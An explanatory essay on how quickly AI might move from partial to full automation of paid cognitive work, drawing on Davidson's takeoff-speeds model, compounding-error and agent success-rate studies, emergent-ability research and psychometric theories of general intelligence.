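One reason AI would automate some tasks before others is that some have more training data. Translators have produced millions of paired sentences for a model to learn from, while hardly anyone records how they calm an angry supplier. Tasks also differ in how closely they resemble pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Summarising a report is much closer to that training than guiding a robot's fingers is.

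A model can learn less from each hour of practice when the task is long. A model can correct a sentence and get feedback within seconds, but a clinical trial takes years to produce one result. If training compute rose in proportion to task length, moving from one-second tasks to one-year tasks would take about 30 million times as much compute, or 7.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson thinks the real range is more like ten seconds to a month, which is about 5 orders of magnitude. He puts little weight on this figure because he isn't sure that training works this way.

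AI also has an advantage on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Suppose a model can write a working program on one attempt in 20. If each attempt is independent, a hundred attempts will include at least one success 99.4% of the time, and automatic tests can pick it out. A hundred drafts of a ten-year business strategy are much less useful, since nobody can tell which one would work. Reliability also matters more when mistakes can't be undone. Davidson contrasts drafting an email, where the sender can delete a bad sentence, with driving, where an error can cause a collision.

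He also mentions tasks that benefit from memorising a great deal or never losing concentration, tasks where skills learned in simulation must carry over to the physical world, and tasks for which developers choose to build specialised systems. People's strengths follow a different pattern. For example, a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do mentally.

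Go shows how much narrower the range is within one activity. An intermediate amateur is about 2,800 points below the best player on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. Each doubling of training compute raised the rating of DeepMind's Go programs by about 300 to 700 points, so closing that gap took four to nine doublings, or roughly 1 to 3 OOMs. Going from just below professional level, where people begin to get paid, to the best player took only 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs. If every kind of work took 1 OOM to cross, but the starting points were spread over 4 OOMs, the whole range would be 5 OOMs.

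### How Davidson got to 5 OOMs

Davidson's figure for differences between domains starts from a forecast by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, who extrapolated the scores of OpenAI's GPT models on a set of language benchmarks. The first benchmark passes 90% about 4 orders of magnitude of compute before the last if scores follow a straight line, and about 5 if they follow an S-shaped curve.

The *Takeoff speeds report* then adjusts this range. The text completion benchmark was almost identical to the models' training task, and leaving it out reduces the gap to about 4 OOMs. Davidson lowers this to 3 because the Chinchilla results of 2022 showed how to get better performance from the same compute by training on more text. He then adds 2 OOMs because researchers choose benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models, whereas paid work varies much more and isn't all language.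 That gives a gap of more than 3 OOMs, with a best guess of about 5.

He considers even 8 plausible, partly because of AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar learned largely by reinforcement learning (trial and error). It was about the same size as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, but took about 4 OOMs more compute to train (around 2 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^19). If some jobs need that kind of training and others don't, the gap widens accordingly.

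The figure of 3 is a rough estimate from data, and raising it to 5 is a judgement. Finnveden's extrapolations omit the benchmark on which models did worst, which makes the range too narrow. They also measure from the first benchmark to the last, which makes it too wide, because the gap starts only at 20% coverage. AlphaStar is weaker evidence because Davidson attributes part of its training compute to the length of its games, which he has already counted separately. Developers also now use reinforcement learning on models that have already learned from text, so trial and error no longer has to start from nothing.

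People who believe in a core of general reasoning have a more basic reply, which is that AI systems have uneven abilities because they lack this core. In 2021 Yudkowsky described the training methods of the time as memorising shallow patterns wherever there is a lot of data. Acquiring the core would plausibly remove much of the disadvantage on tasks with little data or slow feedback, because people learn such tasks from a few examples. It would improve reliability less. Gradualists can reply that developers have so far built only uneven systems, and that researchers can measure how uneven these remain.

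Developers may also narrow the gap by buying data and building simulators for the tasks where AI lags. Practical barriers to automating half a job could narrow it further, while the hardest few percent of tasks could widen it.

### Precursors that don't matter

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in September 2021, mostly in online chats. Yudkowsky accepted that weaker versions of a technology usually come first, but argued that they need not matter. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it could almost do so but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 Flyer, but none was a powered aeroplane that flew 80% slower. No one released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights might similarly do far less than 95% of the work.

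Christiano answered that the Flyer wasn't very important either. Aircraft had to become much better before they changed much, and by then aviation was an industry in which many firms made steady improvements. *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* includes a reader's table that lists the Wright brothers' work as a plausible big discontinuity. Both views can be right, because the Flyer was a jump in what was technically possible but came when aircraft did almost no useful work. The equivalent in AI coverage would be a jump from 0% to perhaps 1%, which is below the 20% where the gap begins.

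Go fit Christiano's view of gradual progress less well. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, was about 3,200 Elo points stronger than the best program of 2012. At the earlier pace of 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in about five. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, he still put AlphaZero roughly ten years ahead of the trend. He attributed the jump to how little anyone had previously invested in Go, but he expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI by the time AGI was close.

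That explanation is reasonable and fits language models, where many well-funded developers compete. It works less well if the decisive advance comes from a neglected approach, as Byrnes expects, because few developers would be working on that approach even if many were working on AI as a whole.

Some of the disagreement had little to do with AI's abilities. Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep imperfect AI out of most of the economy, and he thought a self-driving car that could handle 99% of situations was worth almost nothing commercially. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who joined the discussion, replied that chip design and logistics face fewer such obstacles. If Yudkowsky is right about regulation, AI could cross a wide gap slowly with little effect on economic output until very late. Christiano's growth test would then fail even though his view of the technology was correct.

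Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a clear disagreement when they discussed AI that improves itself. Both accepted that an AI able to reach superintelligence by itself in two hours would come after one that needed two years. They differed over whether the gap between the two would be more than two years. Christiano's rough guess was that the time required halves every year, which would make the gap about 13 years. Yudkowsky expected the time required to fall very quickly once AI passed a threshold.

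### Which arguments for a jump would narrow the gap

By early 2018, AI Impacts had put online a list of arguments for a sudden jump around AGI. It found none of them convincing, though it called the question open. Some of the arguments would narrow the gap in compute, while others would only make progress look sudden.

| Argument for a jump | Main idea | Effect on the gap in compute |
|---|---|---|
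| Human evolution | Small biological changes made people vastly more successful than other apes | Narrower, if small changes to AI do the same |
| Brain size | Somewhat larger brains can do far more | Narrower |
| One algorithm | Intelligence depends on one simple method | Narrower if the method is still missing, unclear if AI already has it |
| Starting high | Even the first working AGI is very capable | Narrower, if earlier versions are useless |
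| Payoff thresholds | Steady technical progress suddenly becomes valuable | Narrower, if most tasks share a threshold |
| Competition with people | Slightly beating people is worth much more than almost matching them | Narrower, if AI catches up on most tasks at similar compute |
| Uneven skills | AI good enough to replace a worker is already far better at some things | None, unless those skills are useless on their own |
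| Intelligence explosion | AI speeds up AI research | None, but AI crosses the gap faster |
| Copying | One AGI quickly becomes millions | None |
| Training costs more than running | Developers who can train AGI can run many copies | None |
| AlphaZero | One program jumped ahead at several games | None directly, but it makes other jumps more likely |

AI Impacts rejects the copying argument with the example of an audio player. Anyone can install a new player on millions of machines, but on most of them it replaces one that is only slightly worse. Copying therefore amplifies an existing jump but doesn't create one.

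Its answer to payoff thresholds helps gradualists less. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceeded 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would hardly jump. The same reasoning suggests that AI developers will pay for huge training runs as soon as full automation looks achievable. That affects when they cross the gap and what it costs them, but not how much compute separates 20% coverage from 100%.

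Comparative advantage is an objection to the competition argument. People differ in skill, and AI's ability relative to theirs varies from task to task, so AI does not overtake people at a single moment. AI Impacts would reconsider if someone showed that people differ very little in some ability that matters almost everywhere.

### What would count against gradualism

Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that people can always look back after a jump and find some precursor. To avoid this, gradualists have to say beforehand what would surprise them. AI Impacts would take jumps around AGI more seriously if recent AI progress turned out to include a large jump on a measure that people had already been trying to improve, though such a jump could still involve only one kind of task. A startling demonstration or a rush of adoption after a change in the law wouldn't be enough, since the underlying ability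 may have improved steadily.

The strongest evidence that the gap is narrow would be a large rise in coverage from a small increase in effective compute. If ten times as much compute took AI from covering 20% of paid cognitive work to covering 80% (an even climb over 5 OOMs implies 36%), the gradualist view would be hard to defend, particularly if the gains were just as large on long, poorly documented and hard-to-check tasks as on programming and mathematics.

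## How sudden jumps can arise without a core of general reasoning

A small increase in compute could bring a large rise in coverage even if AI has thousands of separate skills that improve at a steady pace. This can happen because tasks consist of many steps that must all go right, or because employers have little use for AI that can do only part of a job. Many people would conclude from such a jump that AI had acquired a core of general reasoning, but either of these explanations could account for it instead.

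### Steps that must all succeed

Suppose a task has n steps, an AI gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the AI completes the task with probability p^n.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Raising accuracy on each step from 95% to 99.9% increases the success rate on a 100-step task from less than 1% to about 90%.

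Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task that an AI can complete at least half the time:

longest task = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p ≈ 0.69 ÷ (1 − p)

If errors are independent and a single error ruins the task, an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. A benchmark made of one-step questions would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points. People who looked only at that benchmark might conclude that progress had stalled, just as AI became able to do tasks ten times as long.

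The steps can also be different skills. Suppose a task needs ten skills, and an AI has nine of them at 99% and the tenth at 20%. It succeeds 18% of the time. If the tenth skill improves to 99%, it succeeds 90% of the time. Now suppose that most occupations need this tenth skill, which might be keeping track of a project over several weeks. When AI acquired it, coverage would jump in many occupations at once, which would look much like the arrival of a core. But the AI would not have gained the other nine skills from the tenth. Anyone who had tested the skills separately would have found that nine were already strong, whereas someone who believes in a core would expect most of them to be weak until the core arrived.

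The formula also assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. An AI that errs on 5% of steps but catches and repairs 90% of those errors has an effective error rate of 0.5%. It completes 100 steps 61% of the time instead of 0.6%. Steady improvement in self-checking can therefore produce a jump too. But people and ordinary software can also do the checking, which makes weaker AI useful earlier.

### Why total coverage can still rise smoothly

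A steep curve for each task doesn't imply a steep curve for all tasks together, because a 10-step task becomes feasible long before a 1,000-step task does. Suppose paid tasks range from 1 to 10,000 steps and their lengths are even on a log scale, so that a quarter of them have 1 to 10 steps, another quarter have 10 to 100, and so on. The average success rate across all tasks is then:

| Errors per step | Share of tasks completed |
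|---|---|
| 10% | 19% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 69% |
| 0.01% | 91% |

Each tenfold cut in errors lets the AI do about another quarter of the tasks. Employers who demand higher reliability delay this rise but don't make it steeper. If they insist on a 99% success rate instead of 50%, they can use the AI only for tasks about 1/69 as long, so automating the same tasks takes 1.8 more tenfold cuts in errors.

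If AI covers a task once its success rate passes some fixed level, going from 20% to 100% coverage in this example takes 3.2 tenfold cuts in errors. The gap is 3.2 OOMs of effective compute if each OOM cuts errors tenfold, and about 10.6 OOMs if each OOM only halves them. If every task had between 100 and 1,000 steps, 0.8 tenfold cuts would be enough, and the gap would be 0.8 OOMs if each OOM cut errors tenfold.

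Compounding errors make the gap between partial and full automation narrow only if paid tasks have similar lengths or if errors fall very quickly with compute. Paid work ranges from answering an email in a minute to running a project for a working year, which is about 120,000 minutes. With a spread that wide, compounding is a weak argument for a narrow gap, although it explains why individual tasks can become feasible so suddenly.

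### How failure rates change during a task

A simple version of this model fits real AI agents fairly well. The research organisation METR tests how long a task agents can complete, measured by the time a person would need. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) found that a constant chance of failure for each minute of that time explained METR's results roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra adjustable number. Under Ord's model, an agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

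Under this model, an agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of up to 19 minutes, 90% on tasks of up to 9 minutes, 99% on tasks of up to 52 seconds, and 99.9% on tasks of up to 5 seconds. Jobs differ a great deal in how much failure they tolerate, which spreads automation over a wider range of compute. If one task needs 50% reliability and another of the same length needs 99.9%, the failure rate has to fall almost 700-fold after the first becomes feasible before the second does.

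Sinha and colleagues tested whether the failure rate is constant, using a task that required almost no planning or knowledge. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. Each turn, they named a word and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but without written reasoning even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, later accuracy dropped further, so the models apparently became more error-prone after seeing their own errors.

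Making the models larger did not solve this problem, but training them to reason at length before answering largely did. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in a single turn, while R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If task lengths were spread evenly on a log scale from 1 to 10,000 steps, going from 4 steps to 100 would raise the share of tasks covered by 35 percentage points. A new training method can therefore cause a large jump without a larger model. The experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens in paid work, because it supplied the plan and all the necessary facts, which nobody does in paid work.

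Ord withdrew his constant-rate hypothesis in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

probability of success on a task of length t = exp(−(t ÷ s)^k)

Here s measures how long the agent typically lasts before failing, and k describes how its failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that failure rates fall during a task. He also warned that two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the length of task an agent can complete with 99% reliability.

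That conclusion is now in doubt as well. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curve would look the same if the failure rate were constant within every task but differed between tasks. Suppose an agent fails at a rate of 0.1 per hour on easy tasks and 2 per hour on hard ones, and half the tasks are easy and half are hard. It succeeds at 52% of one-hour tasks and 42% of two-hour tasks. A single constant rate that matched the one-hour result would give 27% for two-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall because most of the long tasks the agent completes are easy.

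Running an agent several times on each task helps separate these explanations, since consistent failure on some tasks and consistent success on others indicates that the tasks differ. Zhao compared repeated runs in METR's data and found no evidence that failure rates fall over the course of a task. For the five strongest agents in the older of two data releases, the results are evidence against a constant or falling rate. But the newer release is less clear, and the method relies on assumptions that can't be verified with the data.

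How the failure rate changes during a task affects how suddenly the task becomes feasible. With a constant failure rate, an agent has to last about 15 times as long to go from 20% to 90% success. If the failure rate falls during the task, with k at 0.6, the agent has to last about 94 times as long. If it rises, with k at 2, the agent has to last only about 4 times as long. A rising failure rate therefore makes individual tasks become feasible more abruptly, though total coverage would still rise gradually if task lengths varied widely.

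### Emergent abilities

Language model benchmarks once seemed to be direct evidence of jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) lists dozens of abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and other simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then improved sharply. On MMLU, a set of questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better. Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

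A model's failure at a task does not prove that it lacks some necessary ingredient. GPT-3 could not reliably tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a later Google model of the same general type, succeeded when trained with about eight times as much compute.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford argued that the sudden jumps known as emergent abilities came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability p. If only a completely correct answer counts, the score is p^5, which is 3% when p is 0.5, 17% at 0.7, 59% at 0.9 and 90% at 0.98. Using a finer measure, the team found that larger models got more of the digits right,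 as Quanta Magazine reported, so the improvement was gradual.

Sudden jumps can also appear when a benchmark turns a continuous score into a pass or fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as reporting only the probability that a score Z is above a threshold τ. The reported ability can then jump even if Z rises smoothly past τ.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six tasks, they found that larger models assigned more probability to the right answer even while accuracy stayed near zero or chance. But they thought all-or-nothing scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right.

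Later research supports both sides to some extent. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a finding by Du and colleagues that some abilities appear only when a model's error in predicting text falls below a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains when researchers use continuous scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together during training. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all. However, some of the remaining evidence concerns abrupt changes within a single training run, which do not show that a slightly larger model would be much more capable.

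Schaeffer and colleagues gave a good reason to think that many jumps are predictable from how tasks are scored, but an employer may care about exactly the kind of score that produces them. An invoice with four of its five digits right is still wrong, so for that task the jump in usefulness is real even though the underlying skill improved smoothly.

The gap depends more on whether different abilities jump at the same amount of compute, and in the examples Wei and colleagues collected, they did not. GPT-3 needed about 13 times as much training compute for four- and five-digit addition as for three-digit addition. Across the whole list, abilities appeared at scales from about 9 × 10^19 to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a range of 4.4 OOMs. The list is only a rough guide to paid work, since it combines different families of models, uses raw rather than effective compute, and includes prompting and training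 techniques as well as tasks. Even if every jump on it was genuine, though, an average over the list would have risen over several OOMs.

### The quantization model

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a theory in 2023 that explains how abrupt learning of individual skills can produce smooth overall progress. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, they suppose that what a network learns comes in discrete units, or quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. Networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first. If the k-th most useful one is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), then after the network has learned n of them,

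remaining error ∝ n^−α

If α is 0.5, for example, halving the remaining error takes four times as many quanta. The total falls smoothly because no single quantum contributes much to it.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial collection of tasks. Networks learned each task suddenly, while their average error fell smoothly. In language models, they found that some predictions improved abruptly with scale and others gradually. They attributed the gradual improvement to predictions that depend on several quanta.

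The theory allows for a core, since one quantum could be necessary for a huge range of work. But if networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first, they should learn such a quantum early. A late jump would require a quantum that is rare in the training data but necessary for most paid work. Managing a project for months could be an example, because people rarely write down everything they do. Networks could also learn a quantum late because it is difficult, though the theory largely leaves out difficulty.

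### Jobs that resist partial automation

Even if AI's skills improve smoothly, coverage can jump because of how people organise work. Davidson points out that a task such as giving a presentation includes learning about the subject, planning, writing, checking for errors and speaking. An AI might be able to write the presentation from a plan in a particular format. But if nobody normally writes plans in that format, creating one could take as long as writing the presentation. Organisations might therefore get little from AI until it could do almost everything.

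This makes each job switch suddenly, but a sudden rise in total coverage requires many jobs to switch together. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses a toy model to show how that could happen. There are 100 low-level tasks, and each job needs a random 90 of them. AI becomes able to do the tasks one by one in random order, but it is useless in a job until it can do 80 of that job's 90 tasks.

The table shows the results of these assumptions and of a variation in which each job needs only 30 tasks and AI becomes usable once it can do 27 of them.

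| Tasks AI can do | 90-task jobs where AI is usable | 90-task jobs fully automated | 30-task jobs where AI is usable | 30-task jobs fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 8% | 0.03% |
| 85 | 0.6% | almost 0% | 28% | 0.3% |
| 87 | 12% | almost 0% | 41% | 0.7% |
| 90 | 100% | almost 0% | 65% | 2% |
| 95 | 100% | almost 0% | 97% | 16% |
| 98 | 100% | 1% | 100% | 49% |
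| 99 | 100% | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When each job needs 90 tasks, AI is useless in nearly all jobs until it can do about 87 tasks, and usable in all of them once it can do three more. Full automation is even more sudden, since 90% of jobs can't be fully automated until AI can do the very last task. The jobs reach full automation almost together because they share so many tasks. When each job needs only 30 tasks, about half are fully automated by the time AI can do 98.

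The effect on the gap depends more on how much of a job AI must be able to do before it is usable than on how many tasks the job has. Suppose every job pays the same, all its tasks are worth the same, and each additional task requires another 0.05 OOMs of effective compute. Without practical barriers, coverage reaches 20% at the 20th task and 100% at the 100th, so the gap between them is 4 OOMs. In Davidson's model, coverage first passes 20% at about the 88th task, which reduces the gap to 0.6 OOMs. With 30-task jobs, it passes 20% at about the 84th, and the gap is only 0.8 OOMs. But if AI became usable in a 90-task job once it could do half the tasks, coverage would pass 20% at around the 50th, and the gap would be about 2.5 OOMs.

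In all these cases, barriers narrow the gap by delaying its start. They don't bring full automation closer, and a few very hard tasks at the end could still keep the gap wide.

Jobs also switch at different times because AI is better at some kinds of task than others. The toy model assigns tasks to jobs at random, whereas real jobs specialise. A translator's tasks have a lot in common with one another and little with a nurse's, so AI that is good with text will reach the threshold for translators first.

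Organisations can also redesign jobs around what AI does well. Davidson cites a 2018 finding by Erik Brynjolfsson that machine learning could automate some tasks in most occupations but few occupations completely, and that getting the benefits usually requires redesigning jobs. Because Davidson counts a task as covered only if the necessary changes would take less than a year, slow redesign lowers coverage at first. If crossing the gap took many decades, organisations would have plenty of time to adapt, but he expects it to take less than 20 years even if the gap is large.

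### The drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Companies have to build software and change their routines to get much out of a chatbot. He expected developers to turn chatbots into "drop-in remote workers", which would use a computer, talk to colleagues and complete projects much as a new employee does. Companies could use these workers without first reorganising around AI. Since reorganising might take longer than building the better AI, he thought the economic value of AI could jump when these workers became available.

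Fast progress can make this jump larger by giving companies a reason to wait instead of automating partially. Suppose that adapting to today's AI costs a company $2 million and saves it $1.5 million a year. If a drop-in AI worker that needs no such preparation is three years away, the company gains $2.5 million by adapting now. If it is one year away, the company loses $500,000 by adapting.

The argument doesn't require a core of general reasoning, because the drop-in worker might differ from earlier AI only in skills such as finding its own information and asking for help. But it does require partial automation to be unattractive, and evidence published in 2025 suggests that it often isn't. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom received an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents stayed in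 charge of every conversation, but those with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, so the company benefited from AI before it could do most of the job.

In *Which Economic Tasks Are Performed with AI?* (2025), Handa and colleagues at Anthropic matched conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, to the tasks that make up each occupation. People used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, but for three quarters or more in only about 4%. If AI were useless until it could do eight ninths of a job, as in Davidson's toy model, the first figure should have been close to the second. The study can't show how well Claude did the work or how much it was worth, and a task could count even if few people in the occupation used Claude for it. Still, the gap between the two figures is hard to reconcile with a threshold near that high for most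 jobs.

A weaker version of Aschenbrenner's argument fits this evidence. Suppose AI can do half of an eight-hour job, but preparing its inputs and checking its output takes three hours. The employer saves one hour. If AI learns to do the other half and no longer needs supervision, the employer saves all eight. Partial automation is worthwhile here, but most of the savings come only with full automation. The jump is smaller when checking is quick, as when a support agent can see at a glance that a suggested reply is wrong.

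### Jumps in ability and jumps in use

The customer-support assistant changed what people did at work without any new jump in what AI could do. Davidson similarly distinguishes takeoff in AI's capabilities from takeoff in its impact, and either can be faster. Regulations and safety concerns might delay the use of very capable AI for decades, so that a sudden rise in ability led to a slow rise in use. Or more advanced AI might be easier to adopt, and use could then catch up quickly with abilities that had been improving for years.

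Task coverage falls between the two, because it also rises when AI becomes easier for organisations to adopt. A drop-in worker that was hardly better than its predecessor at drafting, programming or analysis would score about the same on tests of those skills, but it could still raise coverage a great deal because many more companies would be able to use it.

Davidson's reviewer doubted that a smaller gap is always a good way to represent delays in adoption. A smaller gap and adoption delays both shorten the measured takeoff, but they can affect how it unfolds very differently. For example, AI might speed up the research that improves AI, creating a loop that keeps accelerating. If each improvement takes at least six months to put into use, that delay limits how fast the loop can run, however narrow the gap is. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* recommends modelling such delays directly,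 unless there is a good reason to expect them to shrink towards zero as AI approaches full automation.

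## What differences in human intelligence can say about thresholds

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is usually better than average at arithmetic and at remembering strings of digits. If one underlying quantity explains this, and AI systems have an equivalent, a modest increase in it could improve AI at nearly every kind of work at once. Differences between people might even indicate how much compute that increase would take.

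### Spearman's general factor

The English psychologist Charles Spearman described the pattern in 1904. He collected rankings of a few dozen boys at a preparatory school in four school subjects and in musical talent, and tested how finely each boy could tell musical notes apart. He calculated how strongly each pair of rankings correlated, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

| | French | English | Mathematics | Telling notes apart | Music |
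|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Telling notes apart | | | | | 0.40 |

All 15 correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Musical talent correlated more strongly with classics than with an ear for pitch. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes the positive manifold as one of the most replicated findings in psychology.

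Spearman's explanation was that every kind of mental work draws to some extent on a "common fundamental Function", which psychologists now call the general factor, or g. The simplest version of his model has one such factor:

score on a test = loading × g + a part specific to that test

The loading says how strongly the test depends on g. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another and all the scores are on a common scale, then

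correlation between two tests = loading of the first × loading of the second

Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 on g, arithmetic 0.7 and digit memory 0.6. Vocabulary and arithmetic then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, vocabulary and memory at 0.48, and arithmetic and memory at 0.42. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the differences between people's scores that g accounts for, which here is 64%, 49% and 36%, or about half on average. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* puts the typical figure at 40 to 60% for real intelligence tests.

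The model can be tested against data. If g is the only thing that tests share, one test's correlations with the other tests should be a constant multiple of another's. In Spearman's table, the correlations of classics with the other four abilities are 1.02 to 1.16 times those of French, which is fairly close to constant for such a small sample.

### The same pattern without a general cause

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that correlations like these need no general factor. In his sampling theory, the mind contains a great many small abilities, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Suppose there are 1,000 independent abilities of equal importance and each test uses half. Two tests then share about 250 of the 500 abilities that each one uses, so they correlate at 0.5. In general, if one test uses a share p of the abilities and another uses a share q,

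correlation = √p × √q

This is Spearman's formula with √p and √q as the loadings. Tests that use 64%, 49% and 36% of the abilities have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and they produce the same three correlations as before. In this model, a high loading means only that a test draws on many abilities. One table that Thomson built this way, with no general factor, differed by an average of 0.016 from the table he compared it with. He estimated that reducing random error to that level would take a sample of more than 1,000 people. Larger samples have not distinguished the two models, since *Measuring mental capacity* finds a modern version of Thomson's model statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's.

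Kovacs and Conway revised the sampling idea in 2016. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains that, in their process overlap theory, tests draw on a few general mental processes far more often than on specialised ones. A vocabulary test and a mental rotation test share little subject matter, but both need sustained attention, so people who concentrate well have an advantage on both. On this theory, g summarises how good someone's processes are, much as a share index summarises how companies are doing without causing it.

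A third explanation, mutualism, starts from how children develop. Han van der Maas and other psychologists proposed it in 2006, adapting equations that ecologists use for species that help one another. Each ability grows towards a limit of its own, and it also grows because other abilities do. Learning new words helps a child to reason, for example, and reasoning helps the child to work out what new words mean. In the version that van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, set out, growth stops when

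level of an ability = its own limit + the sum of (strength of link × level) over all the other abilities

Suppose ten abilities have unrelated limits and therefore no common cause. If every link between them has a strength of only 0.075, any two abilities still correlate at 0.5. With equal links, the model implies exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings.

Of these explanations, mutualism fits most naturally with a threshold. In this example, the average ability settles at about 3 times the level it would reach alone. Strengthening the links from 0.075 to 0.1 would raise that to 10 times, and above about 0.11 the equations have no stable level. A small change in the links could therefore raise all the abilities together. But nobody has measured such links directly, and the correlations that mutualism explains are equally consistent with the theories that have no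 links.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Test scores alone can't settle the matter, so psychologists have looked for other evidence. Sampling theory has trouble explaining why some narrow tests have high loadings, because a narrow test should draw on few abilities. Telling two notes apart is about as narrow as a test can be, yet Spearman estimated its correlation with general intelligence at 0.94 after correcting for measurement error. Critics also point out that some apparently unrelated tests correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly. And brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest. *A note on Thomson's sampling theory for correlations among mental tests* (Willerman and Bailey, 1987) concludes from evidence of independent abilities that Thomson was probably wrong.

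None of this is decisive. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the findings behind some of these criticisms are robust, and Kovacs and Conway argue that their version of the theory can predict which tests correlate most. If mutualism is right that correlations build up as abilities strengthen one another, they should be weak in small children, but Gignac argued that g is already stable at the age of three. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was mistaken. Mutualism does explain why scores in early childhood predict later ones poorly and why genes account for more of the differences in g as people grow older. The main objection to g as a real cause is that researchers still disagree about what it is after a century of work.

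Training experiments are more promising, because the theories predict different results. If g is a fixed cause, practice at arithmetic should improve arithmetic alone. If tests sample from a pool of abilities, practice should also improve performance on other tests that use the same abilities. If abilities strengthen one another, as mutualism proposes, the benefit should slowly spread further. Transfer between skills during development is often weak and limited to related abilities. This is evidence against strong links between abilities, but mutualism needs only weak ones.

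The three explanations could each be partly right. A core of general reasoning and thousands of overlapping skills would both produce the positive manifold, so it isn't evidence for the core over the skills. This is the point that matters most for the gap between partial and full automation.

### Why the analogy to machines is attractive

The best case for applying the idea to AI doesn't depend on what g is. Scott Alexander's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) makes it by comparing intelligence with strength. Grip strength in a person's stronger hand correlates at 0.76 with grip strength in the other, and scores on the verbal and mathematical halves of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, correlate at 0.72. We can say that a boxer is stronger than his grandmother without believing in an essence of strength. Muscles share causes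 such as age, health and hormones, so their strengths rise and fall together.

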